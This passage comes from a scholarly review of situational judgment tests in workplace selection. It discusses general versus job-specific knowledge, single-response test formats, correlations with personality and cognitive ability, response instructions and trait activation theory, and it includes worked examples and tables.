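Undergraduates have not managed anyone in a telecommunications company, so whatever they agree on must come from something other than that experience. The graduate students did not judge effectiveness. If only job-specific knowledge mattered for performance, neither group's key should predict the supervisors' ratings.

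All three keys predicted managers' performance ratings. Managers whose answers agreed with undergraduates' views of management tended to get better ratings from their supervisors. The experts' key also explained some differences in ratings that the other two keys did not, and Motowidlo and Beier concluded that general and job-specific knowledge contribute to performance independently. Lievens and Motowidlo add that the two kinds of knowledge predicted performance about equally well.

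The evidence for general knowledge is more direct than the evidence for job-specific knowledge. Job-specific knowledge is measured as the part of the experts' advantage that the other keys don't explain, and that part could include other things. For example, the experts who rated this test were very experienced senior managers, who probably know more than undergraduates about dealing with people in any setting. This method would count that broader knowledge as job-specific.

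The sample of 115 people was also too small to compare the two parts closely. At that size, a correlation of .25 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about .07 to .41. "About equally well" therefore means only that neither part was clearly better, and the true difference could be considerable.

Martin-Raugh, Kochert and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Expertise in Scoring Situational Judgment Tests*, used a similar design to ask whether good experts are worth what they cost. Their SJT measured cross-cultural competence. They made separate scoring keys from the judgments of novices recruited online, people who held the job, and highly trained and experienced experts. They compared how well the keys predicted performance in a year-long study of 350 people. The expert key did best, and it improved on prediction from the job holders' key. They conclude from a cost-benefit analysis that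 paying for such experts may be worthwhile where mistakes in selection are expensive.

This is some support for a kind of knowledge that most people do not pick up at home or at school. But the job holders had job experience too, so experience alone does not seem to be enough to produce the best key. The subject may also matter, because most people grow up within one culture, and their upbringing may teach them less about dealing with other cultures than about helping a colleague, for example.

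Johnson (2023), in *Implicit Trait Policies and Situational Judgment Tests*, tested the 2016 model on existing data from novice and experienced firefighters. Implicit trait policies predicted SJT scores and accounted for part of the relation between personality and those scores. Johnson also used length of service as a proxy for job-specific knowledge and expected it to change how strongly policies related to SJT scores, but it did not. This is only weak evidence against a role for job-specific knowledge, because years of service are a rough guide to what someone has learned, and such knowledge could add to a firefighter's score without changing how strongly policies relate to it.

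### One action per item

Ordinary SJT items make it hard to isolate general knowledge because their options usually differ in several traits at once. In 2009, Motowidlo and three co-authors introduced a simpler format, the single-response SJT. Each item describes a situation and one action someone took, and the test taker rates how effective the action was.

The items come from critical incidents, as ordinary situation descriptions do. But when editing an incident, the developer keeps what the person did, and so doesn't have to collect other possible responses.

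According to Lievens and Motowidlo, a developer can collect the incidents by asking people who know the job for occasions when someone did something especially effective or ineffective, showed a great deal or very little of the trait, or both. One group then rates how effective each action is, and another rates how strongly it expresses the trait. The two sets of ratings should agree closely. As a rough guide, Lievens and Motowidlo suggest a correlation at least as high as an acceptable reliability. If the correlation is lower, the developer can change or drop the actions on which the ratings differ.

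Here are four invented items for a test of prosocial knowledge, with ratings from 1 (very ineffective) to 7 (very effective) by two test takers, Elena and Farid.

| Action | Type | Elena | Farid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lawyer phones a nervous client the evening before a hearing to explain what will happen | Prosocial | 6 | 7 |
| An engineer stays late to show a new colleague how the test equipment works | Prosocial | 7 | 7 |
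| A doctor keeps typing while a patient describes her symptoms | Antisocial | 2 | 5 |
| A volunteer turns a family away from a food bank one minute after closing time | Antisocial | 1 | 5 |

The score is the sum of the ratings for prosocial actions minus the sum for antisocial ones. Elena gets 13 − 3 = 10 and Farid gets 14 − 10 = 4. Farid gave the prosocial actions slightly higher ratings than Elena did, but he is generous to everyone, and the subtraction removes that. In the notation of the earlier equation, where a rating is $a + wT + e$, the difference between a person's average ratings for prosocial ($P$) and antisocial ($A$) actions is

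$$\bar{R}_P - \bar{R}_A = w(\bar{T}_P - \bar{T}_A) + (\bar{e}_P - \bar{e}_A)$$

The constant $a$ cancels, leaving the policy $w$ multiplied by the gap in prosociality between the two kinds of action, plus noise.

If people differed only in how much weight they gave to prosociality, those who rated prosocial actions highest would also rate antisocial actions lowest, and the two average ratings would have a strong negative correlation. Motowidlo and colleagues found a correlation of only −.18 for the Team Role Test in their 2018 study. Differences in how generously people rate all actions could explain this, because they push the correlation upward. But the belief that kindness is effective may also be partly separate from the belief that unkindness is harmful, in which case subtracting one average from the other mixes two beliefs in a single score.

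### Medical students

Kell and colleagues (2014) gave medical students a single-response SJT of prosocial knowledge. Lievens and Motowidlo report how the scores correlated with other measures:

| Measure | Correlation with prosocial knowledge |
|---|---|
| Self-rated agreeableness | .31 |
| Clinical skill in a standardized role play | .20 |
| Clinical performance in primary care | .22 |
| Verbal reasoning | .04 |
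| Grade point average | .03 |

This pattern fits the theory. Agreeable students knew more about effective behavior, and students who knew more did somewhat better with patients. Academic ability seemed unrelated to this knowledge. Lievens and Motowidlo suggest that personality may shape this kind of knowledge more than intelligence does. The near-zero correlations with academic ability are also evidence against the view that every SJT is really an intelligence test.

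But medical schools select students for their grades and reasoning, which restricts the range of both here, as it did among the Yale undergraduates. In a more varied group, verbal reasoning might well correlate with prosocial knowledge. And a correlation of .22 with clinical performance corresponds to only about 5 percent of the variance.

A longer study of medical students is more persuasive evidence that general knowledge is useful before someone has any job experience. Lievens and Sackett (2012), in *The Validity of Interpersonal Skills Assessment Via Situational Judgment Tests*, followed 723 students in Belgium from admission to employment. At admission, the students took a video-based SJT of how to behave effectively with other people. Their scores predicted performance in internships seven years later and in jobs nine years later. The students had not yet worked as doctors when they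 took the test, so it can hardly have measured knowledge gained in that job.

### Testing one profession with items about another

If knowledge of effective behavior is general, someone who knows how doctors should treat patients should also know how lawyers should treat clients. Motowidlo and colleagues describe a 2011 thesis by Martin in which 152 undergraduates took three single-response SJTs, about physicians, engineers and community volunteers. The prosocial policies measured by the three tests correlated between .28 and .52, with an average of .38.

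Motowidlo and four co-authors then combined such items in the 40-item test that the 2018 study used to measure a general prosocial policy. The test has five prosocial and five antisocial actions for each of four professions. The policies for the four professions correlated between .53 and .72 (average .63), and a model with a single common factor fitted them. The total score had a reliability of .90, which is very high for an SJT.

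These correlations are much higher than the average of .22 that Freudenstein and his co-authors found among different measures of the agreeableness policy. Their measures came from different tests, whereas the four sets of professional items share a format, a scoring method and a deliberate contrast between kind and unkind behavior. So the .63 is good evidence that changing the profession makes little difference when everything else stays the same. It doesn't show whether another way of measuring the policy would rank people in the same order.

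The total score correlated .42 with skill in managing emotions, .24 with helpful behavior in role plays, and .22 with both agreeableness and conscientiousness. The equal correlations with the two traits are a little awkward for a test of prosocial knowledge. Conscientious people may know more about treating others well, as the theory allows. They may also just read the items more carefully.

A test that works across professions would be cheap and easy to reuse, and an employer could give it to applicants with no experience. But Lievens and Motowidlo still recommend detailed items about the particular job for certification, technical work and selection into advanced jobs.

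### How well single-response tests predict performance

*The Validity of Single-Response Situational Judgment Tests* (Martín-Raugh, Gallegos and colleagues, 2025) was the first meta-analysis of the format's criterion-related validity. It combined 20 samples totaling 3,685 people. Scores correlated .18 with job performance, or .20 after statistical correction. The 95 percent confidence interval for the uncorrected correlation was .12 to .28, which includes the earlier estimates for conventional SJTs (.20 uncorrected and .26 corrected).

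An uncorrected correlation of .18 corresponds to about 3 percent of the variance in performance. That is modest, but an employer gets roughly the usual validity for less work, because a single-response test doesn't need experts to write and rate sets of options. HumRRO, the research organization where Sullivan and colleagues wrote their guide, also considers the format comparable to other SJTs in reliability and validity. However, test takers have to read more, because each rating requires a new scenario.

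Most of the studies in the meta-analysis took place in laboratories, where little depended on the answers. Job applicants have a reason to rate kind actions highly whatever they believe, and they can easily identify those actions in a test where every action is plainly kind or unkind. The average of .18 is therefore a better guide to what the tests can predict when people answer candidly than to how they would work in hiring.

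Coefficient alpha for single-response tests ranged from .37 to .93 and averaged .82, well above the .57 in the review of SJTs that Sullivan and colleagues cite. If the two kinds of test measure the same thing, the more reliable tests should predict better, but single-response tests predict no better than conventional ones. Correcting the validities for measurement error in the test alone gives .18 / √.82, or about .20, for single-response tests. For conventional tests, using their average test-retest reliability of .61, it gives .20 / √.61, or about .26.

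These reliabilities come from different sets of studies, so the comparison is rough. But the result is what one would expect if single-response tests measured general knowledge well and missed some of the job-specific knowledge that conventional tests also measure.

### Knowing and doing

Motowidlo and colleagues distinguish sharply between interpersonal knowledge, which an SJT can measure, and interpersonal skill, which it cannot. A medical student may rate "sit down and ask what worries her most" as a very effective way to calm a frightened patient, but still stand at the end of the bed talking about dosages. Measuring skill requires watching people deal with others, for example in a role play.

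The data fit this distinction. Prosocial knowledge correlated .20 with clinical skill in the role play Kell and colleagues used, and the 40-item test correlated .24 with helpful behavior in role plays. Short performances are noisy measures of skill, so the true relations are probably somewhat stronger, but knowledge and skill clearly differ. The theory requires only a positive relation, so these low correlations do not count against it.

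Practice might help people act on what they know. *Work Experience As a Moderator of the Relationship between Prosocial Knowledge* (Torres, Gilberto and colleagues, 2019) found that the link between prosocial knowledge and job performance depended on work experience. But participants rated their own performance, and people who know what good behavior looks like may simply describe themselves that way.

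A person may also know what to do and be able to do it, but not want to. In a study of 71 undergraduates that Oostrom and colleagues cite, peers rated how agreeable the students typically were. The policy for agreeableness helped predict these ratings even after the researchers accounted for the students' own questionnaire answers. This result is compatible with two explanations. People who believe that kindness works may behave more kindly for that reason, in which case the policy score measures knowledge that guides behavior. Or the score may pick up some of the disposition that the questionnaire missed, in which case it is partly a measure of personality.

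### When more of a trait is not better

The method that Lievens and Motowidlo recommend works best if effectiveness rises steadily with the trait, which it often doesn't. Quietly doing a late colleague's part of the report is very agreeable, but the experts in the invented example rated it only 3.5 out of 7. Helping may be effective up to a point and then start to hide a problem that the colleague needs to solve.

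Lievens and Motowidlo handle such cases through test design. They recommend that every option be either effective and high in the trait or ineffective and low in it, and that developers adjust or drop options that do not fit. This is reasonable if the test is meant to measure whether people know that a trait is generally effective. Motowidlo and colleagues also include the exceptions in their theory, because people learn on the job when a trait is more or less effective.

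But not every exception is specific to a job. Many people learn from friends and family that too much help can do harm, and this is surely part of knowing how to treat others. A test with only very kind and very unkind actions, such as the 2006 agreeableness test, cannot detect that knowledge. It also cannot show whether effectiveness keeps rising with kindness or peaks at a moderate level.

In a 2016 commentary on the proposal, Crook objected to deliberately merging trait expression with effectiveness. An ordinary SJT can help with job analysis, the study of what a job requires. If experts rate how effective the options are and other people rate the traits they express, comparing the ratings shows which traits are effective in that job. Such ratings showed, for example, that prosocial options were much more effective in the Team Role Test than in the student test. A test can't reveal these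 differences if its developer has removed every option on which the ratings disagree.

Lievens and Motowidlo ask developers to analyze the job first and to collect both sets of ratings before dropping any response options. Developers could easily keep this information, along with the discarded options, and use it to check whether expressing the trait is effective across the whole range of situations in the job.

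Crook was also concerned that applicants and employers might not accept a test with less detail about the situation. Lievens and Motowidlo had already answered part of this concern by arguing that items about general knowledge can still describe work, and that developers can film these items, a format applicants tend to prefer to written questions.

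## How strongly the scores reflect personality and cognitive ability

If SJTs measure knowledge that personality and cognitive ability help people acquire, the scores should correlate with both, but not closely. Construct saturation is how strongly test scores reflect an attribute, such as a personality trait or cognitive ability.

The main figures come from a meta-analysis by McDaniel, Hartman, Whetzel and Grubb (2007), *Situational Judgment Tests, Response Instructions, and Validity*. A meta-analysis averages results across studies and gives more weight to larger samples. This one has separate averages for tests with knowledge instructions (what one should do) and tests with behavioral tendency instructions (what one would do). The correlations below include a correction for measurement error.

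| Attribute | Knowledge instruction | Behavioral tendency instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | .35 | .19 |
| Agreeableness | .19 | .37 |
| Conscientiousness | .24 | .34 |
| Emotional stability | .12 | .35 |
| Extraversion | .15 | .08 |
| Openness | .12 | .11 |

Squaring these correlations gives the share of variance in scores associated with each trait and with ability. Under the behavioral tendency instruction, that share is 14 percent for agreeableness (.37 squared), 12 percent each for conscientiousness and emotional stability, and only 4 percent for ability. Under the knowledge instruction, it is 12 percent for ability, 6 percent for conscientiousness and 4 percent for agreeableness. The shares for extraversion and openness are never much above 2 percent.

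One cannot just add up the shares for the traits, because people who describe themselves as agreeable also tend to describe themselves as conscientious and calm. If $k$ traits each correlate $r$ with the score and $c$ with one another, together they explain

$$R^2 = \frac{k\,r^2}{1 + (k-1)\,c}$$

Three traits each correlate about .35 with scores under the behavioral tendency instruction. If we assume, for illustration, that they correlate .30 with one another, together they explain 3 × .1225 / 1.6, or 23 percent of the variance. Adding their squared correlations would give 37 percent, but that ignores the overlap among the traits. Including cognitive ability raises the total to about 27 percent if ability is unrelated to the traits. A similar calculation for the knowledge instruction, allowing for its unequal correlations, gives a total of about 20 percent.

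So roughly three quarters of the variance in SJT scores is unrelated to ability or these traits. At the average test-retest reliability of .61 that Sullivan and colleagues cite, chance accounts for 39 percent of the variance, which leaves around 35 or 40 percent that is stable but unexplained. Knowledge of effective behavior could be a large part of this, but so could narrower traits that the Big Five miss, or a habit of using the ends of the rating scale.

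### Why the instruction should matter

The knowledge instruction calls for maximal performance, so intelligence should help. The behavioral tendency instruction makes the same item more like a personality questionnaire item. "I would meet my colleague and offer help" is a more specific version of "I like to help others". The scoring key still rewards effective options, so people score high by saying they would choose them. Since the effective options are usually considerate and dependable, agreeable and conscientious people will score higher if everyone answers candidly.

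This may also explain why extraversion does not follow the pattern. Its correlation with scores falls from .15 to .08 under the behavioral tendency instruction, when it should rise if that instruction simply made scores reflect personality more strongly. Oostrom and colleagues found that candidates at a Dutch consultancy considered the more extraverted responses slightly less effective on average. Where experts agree with them, an extravert who candidly reports such a response, like taking over a meeting, gets no credit for it.

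The correlation with emotional stability changes the most, rising from .12 to .35. This may be because anxious people know the best response but admit that they would avoid it. Another possible explanation is that both measures are now self-descriptions. People with a flattering view of themselves will say on the questionnaire that they are calm and on the SJT that they would act sensibly, so the two scores will correlate even if neither claim is true. The average correlations are compatible with both explanations, and the same doubt applies to the higher correlations for agreeableness and conscientiousness.

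### The same items under both instructions

The table compares different tests as well as different instructions. Perhaps developers who want to measure interpersonal behavior write items about quarrels and favors and ask what people would do, while developers who want to measure judgment write items about planning and ask what people should do. A difference caused by the content of the items would then look like an effect of the instructions.

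McDaniel and his co-authors therefore made a stronger comparison, using only studies in which the same items carried both instructions.

| Attribute | Knowledge, same items | Behavioral tendency, same items | Change, same items | Change, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | .28 | .17 | −.11 | −.16 |
| Conscientiousness | .21 | .33 | +.12 | +.10 |
| Agreeableness | .14 | .20 | +.06 | +.18 |

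Most or all of the effect remains for ability and conscientiousness, but two thirds of it disappears for agreeableness. The correlation with agreeableness under the behavioral tendency instruction also falls from .37 to .20, or from 14 percent of the variance to 4. The comparison uses fewer studies, so the exact figures are less certain, but .37 is evidently a poor estimate of the correlation when a developer changes "should" to "would" in an existing test.

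*Effects of Response Instructions on Faking a Situational Judgment Test*, by Nguyen, Biderman and McDaniel, is one of the studies with identical content. Its 203 participants picked the best and worst response to each situation and also the responses they would be most and least likely to make, so both the items and the people were the same under the two instructions. But someone who has just marked a response as the best one may be reluctant to admit that they wouldn't do it, which would make the two instructions look more alike than they are.

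Random assignment avoids the problem, because each person sees only one instruction. Lievens, Sackett and Buyse (2009), in *The Effects of Response Instructions on Situational Judgment Test Performance and Validity*, randomly gave 2,184 medical college candidates the same SJT with one of the two instructions. These were real applicants, so they had strong reason to give the best answer under either instruction. Scores again correlated more highly with cognitive ability under the knowledge instruction. This is the best evidence that the instruction itself changes how much ability matters.

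In *Be Careful What You Ask for*, Ployhart and Ehrhart compared six common test instructions. In the first phase, 486 people completed one version each. Several weeks later, 231 people completed all six. Although the items were identical, scores from "would do" and "should do" instructions correlated only weakly.

The weak correlation looks like strong evidence that the two questions measure different things, but SJTs are noisy enough to explain some of the weakness. If both versions had a reliability of .61, we would expect them to correlate at no more than .61 even if they measured exactly the same attribute. A weak correlation also doesn't show why people's answers to the two versions differ. A person who knows the right response but admits to doing something else will lower it, and so will a person who answers one version carelessly.

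McDaniel and his co-authors also tested directly whether the content of "would do" and "should do" items differs. They showed items to 23 experts and asked which instruction each had originally carried. The experts were right 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance, so there was no obvious difference between the two kinds of item.

This is more reassuring about single items than about whole tests, because slight differences accumulate. If the experts' small edge was real and their errors were independent across items, taking the majority of their guesses on a 31-item test would identify its instruction nearly four times in five. The content might also have differed in ways the experts didn't recognize as clues to the instruction. For example, tests with behavioral tendency instructions could contain more situations that call for kindness. Such a difference would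 help explain why the effect for agreeableness shrinks so much when the items are the same.

### An average over very different tests

SJT scores correlate .35 with cognitive ability on average, well below what one would expect between two intelligence tests. This is evidence against the view that SJTs in general are simply intelligence tests, but the SJTs included in the average differ greatly.

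In a meta-analysis, a confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average correlation and narrows as studies accumulate. A credibility interval estimates how much the true correlations differ from one test or setting to another, after allowing for chance differences between samples. More studies will not narrow it if the tests really differ. For cognitive ability, the average correlation over both instructions was .32, with a credibility interval from .08 to .57.

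Cognitive ability accounts for less than 1 percent of the variance in scores at the bottom of that range and 32 percent at the top. Correcting for measurement error in the SJT as well could raise the .57 correlation to as much as .73 (.57 divided by the square root of .61), and a test with a correlation that high may well be largely a reasoning test. The old complaint that *How Supervise?* was essentially an intelligence test could therefore be right without applying to the video test that a medical school uses.

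The instruction explains only a little of this spread. If the interval covers the middle 80 percent of true correlations, as is usual, their standard deviation is about .19. The average correlations under the two instructions differ by .16. Even if half the tests had used each instruction, that difference would produce a standard deviation of only .08, which would account for less than a fifth of the variance among tests. Most of the variation must come from other sources, such as the content of the items, the scoring key, the reading load or the range of ability among the people tested.

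An SJT with long written scenarios may correlate highly with cognitive ability just because some people read faster and more accurately than others. *Situational judgment test as an additional tool in a medical admission test* reports correlations among the parts of an entrance examination that combined an SJT with four natural science tests and a test of text comprehension. The SJT correlated very weakly with the science tests but moderately strongly with text comprehension. Text comprehension also correlated with every other part of the examination, so it may partly reflect general ability. In addition, the SJT used behavioral tendency instructions, which tend to lower correlations with ability. Still, if general reasoning had been what helped applicants on the SJT, one would expect stronger correlations with the science tests.

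The average correlation with cognitive ability has changed with the collection of studies. In 2001, *Use of Situational Judgment Tests to Predict Job Performance* put it at .46, based on 79 correlations and 16,984 people. Six years later it was .32, which means the shared variance had fallen from 21 percent to 10. Neither figure is a fixed property of the method, so a developer who wants to know how much a particular test depends on ability has to measure it.

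More recent reviews add to these averages without replacing them. Martín-Raugh and colleagues combined the correlations of single-response tests with personality and emotional intelligence. They report that all the associations were positive and that the pattern resembled the one for conventional SJTs. *Validity of constructed‐response situational judgement tests in health professions education* covers 27 studies of tests in which applicants compose their own answers, but it focuses on outcomes such as professionalism and communication, so it doesn't establish how much such tests depend on personality or ability. Kepes, Keener and colleagues (2024), in *An integrative, systematic review of the situational judgment test literature*, surveyed 524 documents from several disciplines and found the literature fragmented. They propose four broad directions for future research, one of which is still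 what SJTs measure.

### What the correlations can separate

The 2007 average correlation of .19 with agreeableness under the knowledge instruction could come from tests of the trait, of knowledge or of a mixture. But the correlations are too low, even allowing for noise, to fit the simplest version of the trait account, in which an SJT is a noisy personality test. Correcting the highest figure in the table for noise in the SJT as well would raise it to at most .37 / √.61 = .47. Agreeableness would then be associated with about 22 percent of the stable differences in scores, and most of what the test reliably measures would still be something else.

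A defender of the trait account can reply that few SJT developers were trying to measure traits. Olaru, Burrus and colleagues (2019), in *Situational Judgment Tests as a method for measuring personality*, say that SJTs built to do so are still rare. To build one for dependability, a part of conscientiousness, they gave interviewees the definition of the trait and asked for incidents that fitted it. The usual method starts with good and bad job performance, so the resulting tests measure traits only by accident.

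But designing an SJT to measure a trait doesn't guarantee that its scores will correlate strongly with that trait. *Assessing distinguishable social skills in medical admission* reports on two SJTs designed to measure agency (being assertive and taking the lead) and communion (being warm and cooperative). Among 575 people who also completed personality measures, the agency test correlated only .10 with agentic personality, and the communion test only .15 with communal personality. The tests' reliabilities were reasonable for SJTs, at .63 and .70. Correcting for measurement error in both the SJTs and the personality measures raises the correlations to about .14 and .20.

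The tests did at least separate the two attributes in the right direction. People with more communal personalities did slightly worse on the agency test (−.14), and agentic personality was unrelated to the communion test (−.01). These results show that a developer's intention to measure a trait is not evidence that the test measures it. They don't show that the format can't measure personality, since some developers have reported much closer agreement for tests of narrow traits.

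A low correlation can also come from a flaw in the personality questionnaire. In *Using selection tests to hire autistic employees*, a ten-item agreeableness scale had a reliability of .82 among neurotypical participants but only .10 among autistic participants. Even a perfectly reliable test of agreeableness could not be expected to correlate above .32 with the scale in the autistic group. Reliabilities this low are unusual, but researchers who judge an SJT by its correlation with a questionnaire assume that the questionnaire measures the trait well in the people who took it.

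When the items are identical and only the instruction changes from "should" to "would", the correlation with conscientiousness rises from .21 to .33. If people always answered from their knowledge of what works, the correlation would not change. Answers about what people would do must therefore also draw on their dispositions or their beliefs about their dispositions. This is evidence against the claim that SJTs measure procedural knowledge whatever the instruction.

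The correlations with traits are compatible with the claim that tests with knowledge instructions measure knowledge, and they support Lievens and Motowidlo. Test takers answer no questions about themselves, yet agreeable and conscientious people still do somewhat better, as the theory of implicit trait policies predicts. The correlation with agreeableness is cleaner evidence, because careful reading could explain the advantage of conscientious people but hardly that of agreeable ones. On identical items, however, that correlation is only .14, or 2 percent of the variance. Agreeable people may well know more about effective behavior, but this gives them a very small advantage on the average test.

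The mixture account fits all these results, partly because it is compatible with so many possible results. Its best support is the wide credibility interval, since different tests would contain different mixtures. But the knowledge account can also explain the interval. Intelligence may help people learn how to plan a project, and agreeableness may help them learn how to calm a customer. Tests of these two kinds of knowledge would then correlate differently with ability and agreeableness, even though both measured only knowledge.

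For tests with knowledge instructions, the knowledge account is the better working hypothesis because it explains why traits should matter when the question is about effectiveness. Scores on tests with behavioral tendency instructions probably reflect both knowledge and self-description. More correlations of the same kind will not show how much each contributes, but an experiment that changed what people know without changing their personality or ability could provide better evidence. For example, teaching people for an afternoon how to deal with colleagues who are late should raise their scores if the test measures that knowledge, and is unlikely to make them more agreeable or intelligent. The researcher would still have to check that they had learned how to deal with such colleagues and not just how to answer the test.

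## How cues in a situation bring out traits

The correlations between personality and SJT scores average over items that describe very different situations. For example, a quarrel with a customer gives people much more chance to be considerate than a jammed printer does. If a trait affects answers only when the situation gives people a chance to express it, the trait could strongly influence answers to some items even when the average correlation is low.

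### Relevance and strength

Tett and Burnett (2003), in *A personality trait-based interactionist model of job performance*, developed this idea into trait activation theory. They built on Tett and Guterman's (2000) principle that people express a trait in response to cues relevant to it. Trait relevance is the degree to which a situation offers an opportunity to express a trait. For example, a colleague in tears is relevant to agreeableness, because people can comfort the colleague or look away, but hardly relevant to openness.

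For a trait to show, people must also have a real choice about how to act. Situational strength is the pressure a situation puts on everyone to act the same way. *Effects of situation descriptions on the construct-related validity* (Schaepers, Freudenstein and colleagues, 2020) compares a strong situation to a red traffic light and a weaker one to a yellow light. Almost everyone stops at red, so only the yellow light separates cautious drivers from hasty ones.

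A small model, invented for illustration, keeps relevance and strength apart. Suppose the probability that someone helps a colleague is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r\theta + s)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the person's agreeableness in standard deviations from the mean, $r$ is how relevant the situation is to agreeableness, and $s$ is the pressure on everyone to help.

| Situation | $r$ | $s$ | Agreeable person ($\theta = 1$) | Disagreeable person ($\theta = -1$) |
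|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 0 | 0 | .50 | .50 |
| Relevant and weak | 1 | 0 | .73 | .27 |
| Relevant and strong | 1 | 4 | .99 | .95 |

An observer could tell the two people apart only in the relevant and weak situation.

Tett and Burnett place cues at three levels. Task cues come from the work itself, such as a deadline. Social cues come from other people, such as a colleague's embarrassment, and organizational cues come from the employer's rules and culture, such as a bonus for individual output. Tett and Burnett also distinguish five ways a situation can affect the expression of a trait. A job demand is an opportunity to express the trait in a way the employer values. A distracter prompts people to express it in a way that interferes with the work, as a chatty office does for a sociable accountant. A constraint, such as a call center's fixed script, leaves little room for the trait,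 and a releaser, such as a system failure the script doesn't cover, temporarily removes the constraint. A facilitator makes an existing cue easier to notice.

### Rewording the late-report item

The late-report item contains a social cue (a colleague in difficulty) and a task cue (a threatened deadline), so the same answer could express agreeableness or conscientiousness. Other ways of continuing the item's opening, "You and a colleague are writing a joint report", would separate the two traits.

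| Continuation | What it should bring out |
|---|---|
| The colleague's part is late. The colleague has been caring for a sick parent and apologizes, close to tears. The client is in no hurry. | Agreeableness |
| Both parts are finished, but nobody has checked the figures. Checking them would take all evening, and the client rarely reads them. | Conscientiousness |
| The colleague's part is late because the server is down. It will be running again at noon, well before the deadline. | Neither, because there is no relevant cue |
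| The colleague's part is late. Your manager has told you both in writing to meet today and agree on a new date. | Neither, because the situation is too strong |

The second version also needs new response options, such as checking the figures tonight or sending the report as it is. The original options are all ways of dealing with a late colleague, so a conscientious person would have no way to show the trait.

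Trait activation predicts that reading about the sick parent will widen the gap in helpfulness between agreeable and disagreeable test takers. A general increase in helpfulness would not alone show that the cue had activated a trait, because helping is also more effective in that version, and anyone who knows this should change their answers.

### Revisions and tests of the theory

Liu, Chen and Zhu (2019), in *How Does One Take on the Attributes of One's Associates?*, trace the theory from its origins through the 2003 model to an expanded one. In its developed form, the theory also covers what happens after someone expresses a trait. For example, if a manager thanks an employee for helping, the employee has a reason to help again.

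Most tests of the theory have examined whether a feature of a job changes how strongly a trait relates to behavior or performance. About 60 percent of 262 such effects, from studies between 2011 and 2019, were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 5 percent, so the theory has some support. But journals are more likely to publish significant results, and the count doesn't show how large the effects were.

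Assessment centers provide a test of the theory in a setting closer to SJTs. A candidate who seems considerate in one assessment-center exercise often seems less so in another. According to the theory, candidates should look consistent only across exercises that give them similar opportunities to show the trait. Lievens, Chasteen and colleagues, in *Large-Scale Investigation of the Role of Trait Activation Theory*, pooled correlations from 30 sets of assessment-center data and found support for this prediction.

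The claim that strong situations make people behave alike has weaker support. Psychologists have long treated it as a maxim, but *Revisiting situational strength* (Li, Balliet and colleagues, 2024) describes the earlier evidence for it as inconclusive.

### Writing a description that activates one trait

For an SJT answer to express a disposition, the description must contain a cue for that disposition, few cues for others, and no instruction or obvious duty that determines the answer. Lievens and Schäpers explain how developers of "construct-driven" SJTs, which are meant to measure a particular trait, try to achieve this. Psychologists who know the trait write the situations instead of collecting them from job holders. The descriptions tend to be shorter and less detailed than usual. The response options differ in how much of the one trait they express, test takers normally say what they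 would do, and points are given for expressing the trait instead of for effectiveness.

Mussel and two co-authors built one of the more successful tests of this kind in 2018. In one item for self-discipline, it is early evening and the test taker has to give a presentation at an important meeting the next day. Two options are to do the work promptly, and the others are to relax in front of the television first or to enjoy the evening and improvise. The unfinished presentation is a task cue for self-discipline, and because nobody is watching, people are free to put it off.

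The test measures five narrow traits with 22 items each. Its scores correlated .59 on average with questionnaires for the same traits and about zero with questionnaires for the other traits. These results are far better than those of the tests of agency and communion, and they show that the SJT format can produce scores that closely follow self-described personality.

It is less clear whether the scores match personality as other people see it. When Schaepers and colleagues gave half-length versions of the test to 158 adults, the average correlation was .45 with self-ratings but only .21 with ratings by someone who knew the person. Some drop is to be expected because acquaintances cannot see everything, but the test probably also agrees with questionnaires partly because both are self-descriptions. Deleting the situation descriptions did not reliably change either average, which is some evidence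 against the view that the cues in them had activated the traits.

### Do weak situations reveal more personality?

Freudenstein, Schäpers and colleagues (2024), in *The influence of situational strength on the relation of personality*, used data from 707 people to test whether personality was more closely related to SJT performance on items that described weaker situations. They found that it was not, and for extraversion and emotional stability the relation was, if anything, closer when the situation contained more constraints.

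One possible reason is that a constraint can itself be a relevant cue. Having no time and no authority to act limits what anyone can do, but anxious and calm people also differ in such situations. In the small model above, adding the constraint would raise both $r$ and $s$, so the expected effect could disappear or even reverse.

The pressure in an SJT is also imaginary. A manager's written order is hard to ignore in an office, but a test-taker who ignores one loses only a few points. Developers usually want test-takers to choose different options, so SJTs may contain few situations strong enough to test the claim. The result is therefore better evidence against using situational strength to explain SJT scores than against the idea that strong situations restrict behavior in real life.

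### Reading the same scene differently

Test takers can interpret the cue that a developer puts into a description in different ways. Anna may read "The colleague's part is late" to mean that the colleague is overwhelmed, while Ben may think the colleague is taking advantage. Situation construal is how a person perceives and interprets a situation, and it could lead Anna and Ben to different answers even if they agreed completely about when kindness works.

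Rockstuhl, Ang and colleagues began the research for *Putting Judging Situations Into Situational Judgment Tests* (2015) by having twelve international managers watch four videos of difficult encounters between people from different cultures and reason aloud about what they would do next. The transcripts contained 382 judgments about the situations, and 82 percent were about the intentions, emotions or thoughts of the people in the videos.

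In the second study, 132 business students in Singapore watched seven such videos. After each one they described in their own words what the people were thinking, feeling and intending, and then what they themselves would do next. One pair of raters graded how well each student understood the people, and another pair graded how effective the proposed action was. The students then spent three months on a project in culturally mixed teams, and their teammates rated them at the end. A further study repeated this with 188 MBA students.

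| | Business students | MBA students |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two judgments | .48 | .49 |
| Extra variance in task performance from judging the people | 4% | 4% |
| Extra variance in helping teammates from judging the people | 4% | 6% |

The extra variance is what judging the people explained after controlling for judging the response, cognitive ability, the Big Five, and several kinds of experience. In both studies, judging the response no longer predicted helpfulness once judging the people was in the model. Understanding a teammate may matter more for knowing when to help than for doing one's own share of the work. But both samples worked in culturally mixed teams, where misunderstandings are common. Reading people accurately may add less when teammates share a culture.

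An ordinary SJT would not have collected this information, because it has no question about the people in the situation. Rockstuhl and colleagues also checked whether the extra question changed the predictive value of the usual one. Another 89 students gave only their own response to each video. The quality of these responses correlated .38 with task performance and .29 with helping, compared with .44 and .28 when students had also described the people. The differences were not statistically reliable, but a difference of .20 could easily go undetected in samples this small, and the 89 students came from another year's course instead of being assigned at random.

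### Scoring the choice of a cue

Grading written answers is slow, so Wang, Oostrom and Schollaert (2023), in *The importance of situation evaluation and the ability to identify criteria*, developed a multiple-choice version. They used an eight-item SJT of cooperativeness and labeled each piece of information in the descriptions. In one item, the test taker (A) has an urgent task from a superior, (B) has drawn up a plan that may have problems, (C) does not know where the problems are, (D) is worried that they will cause trouble, and (E) could call a meeting to discuss the plan, which would take time. The test taker picks the most crucial piece of information and then rates three possible responses.

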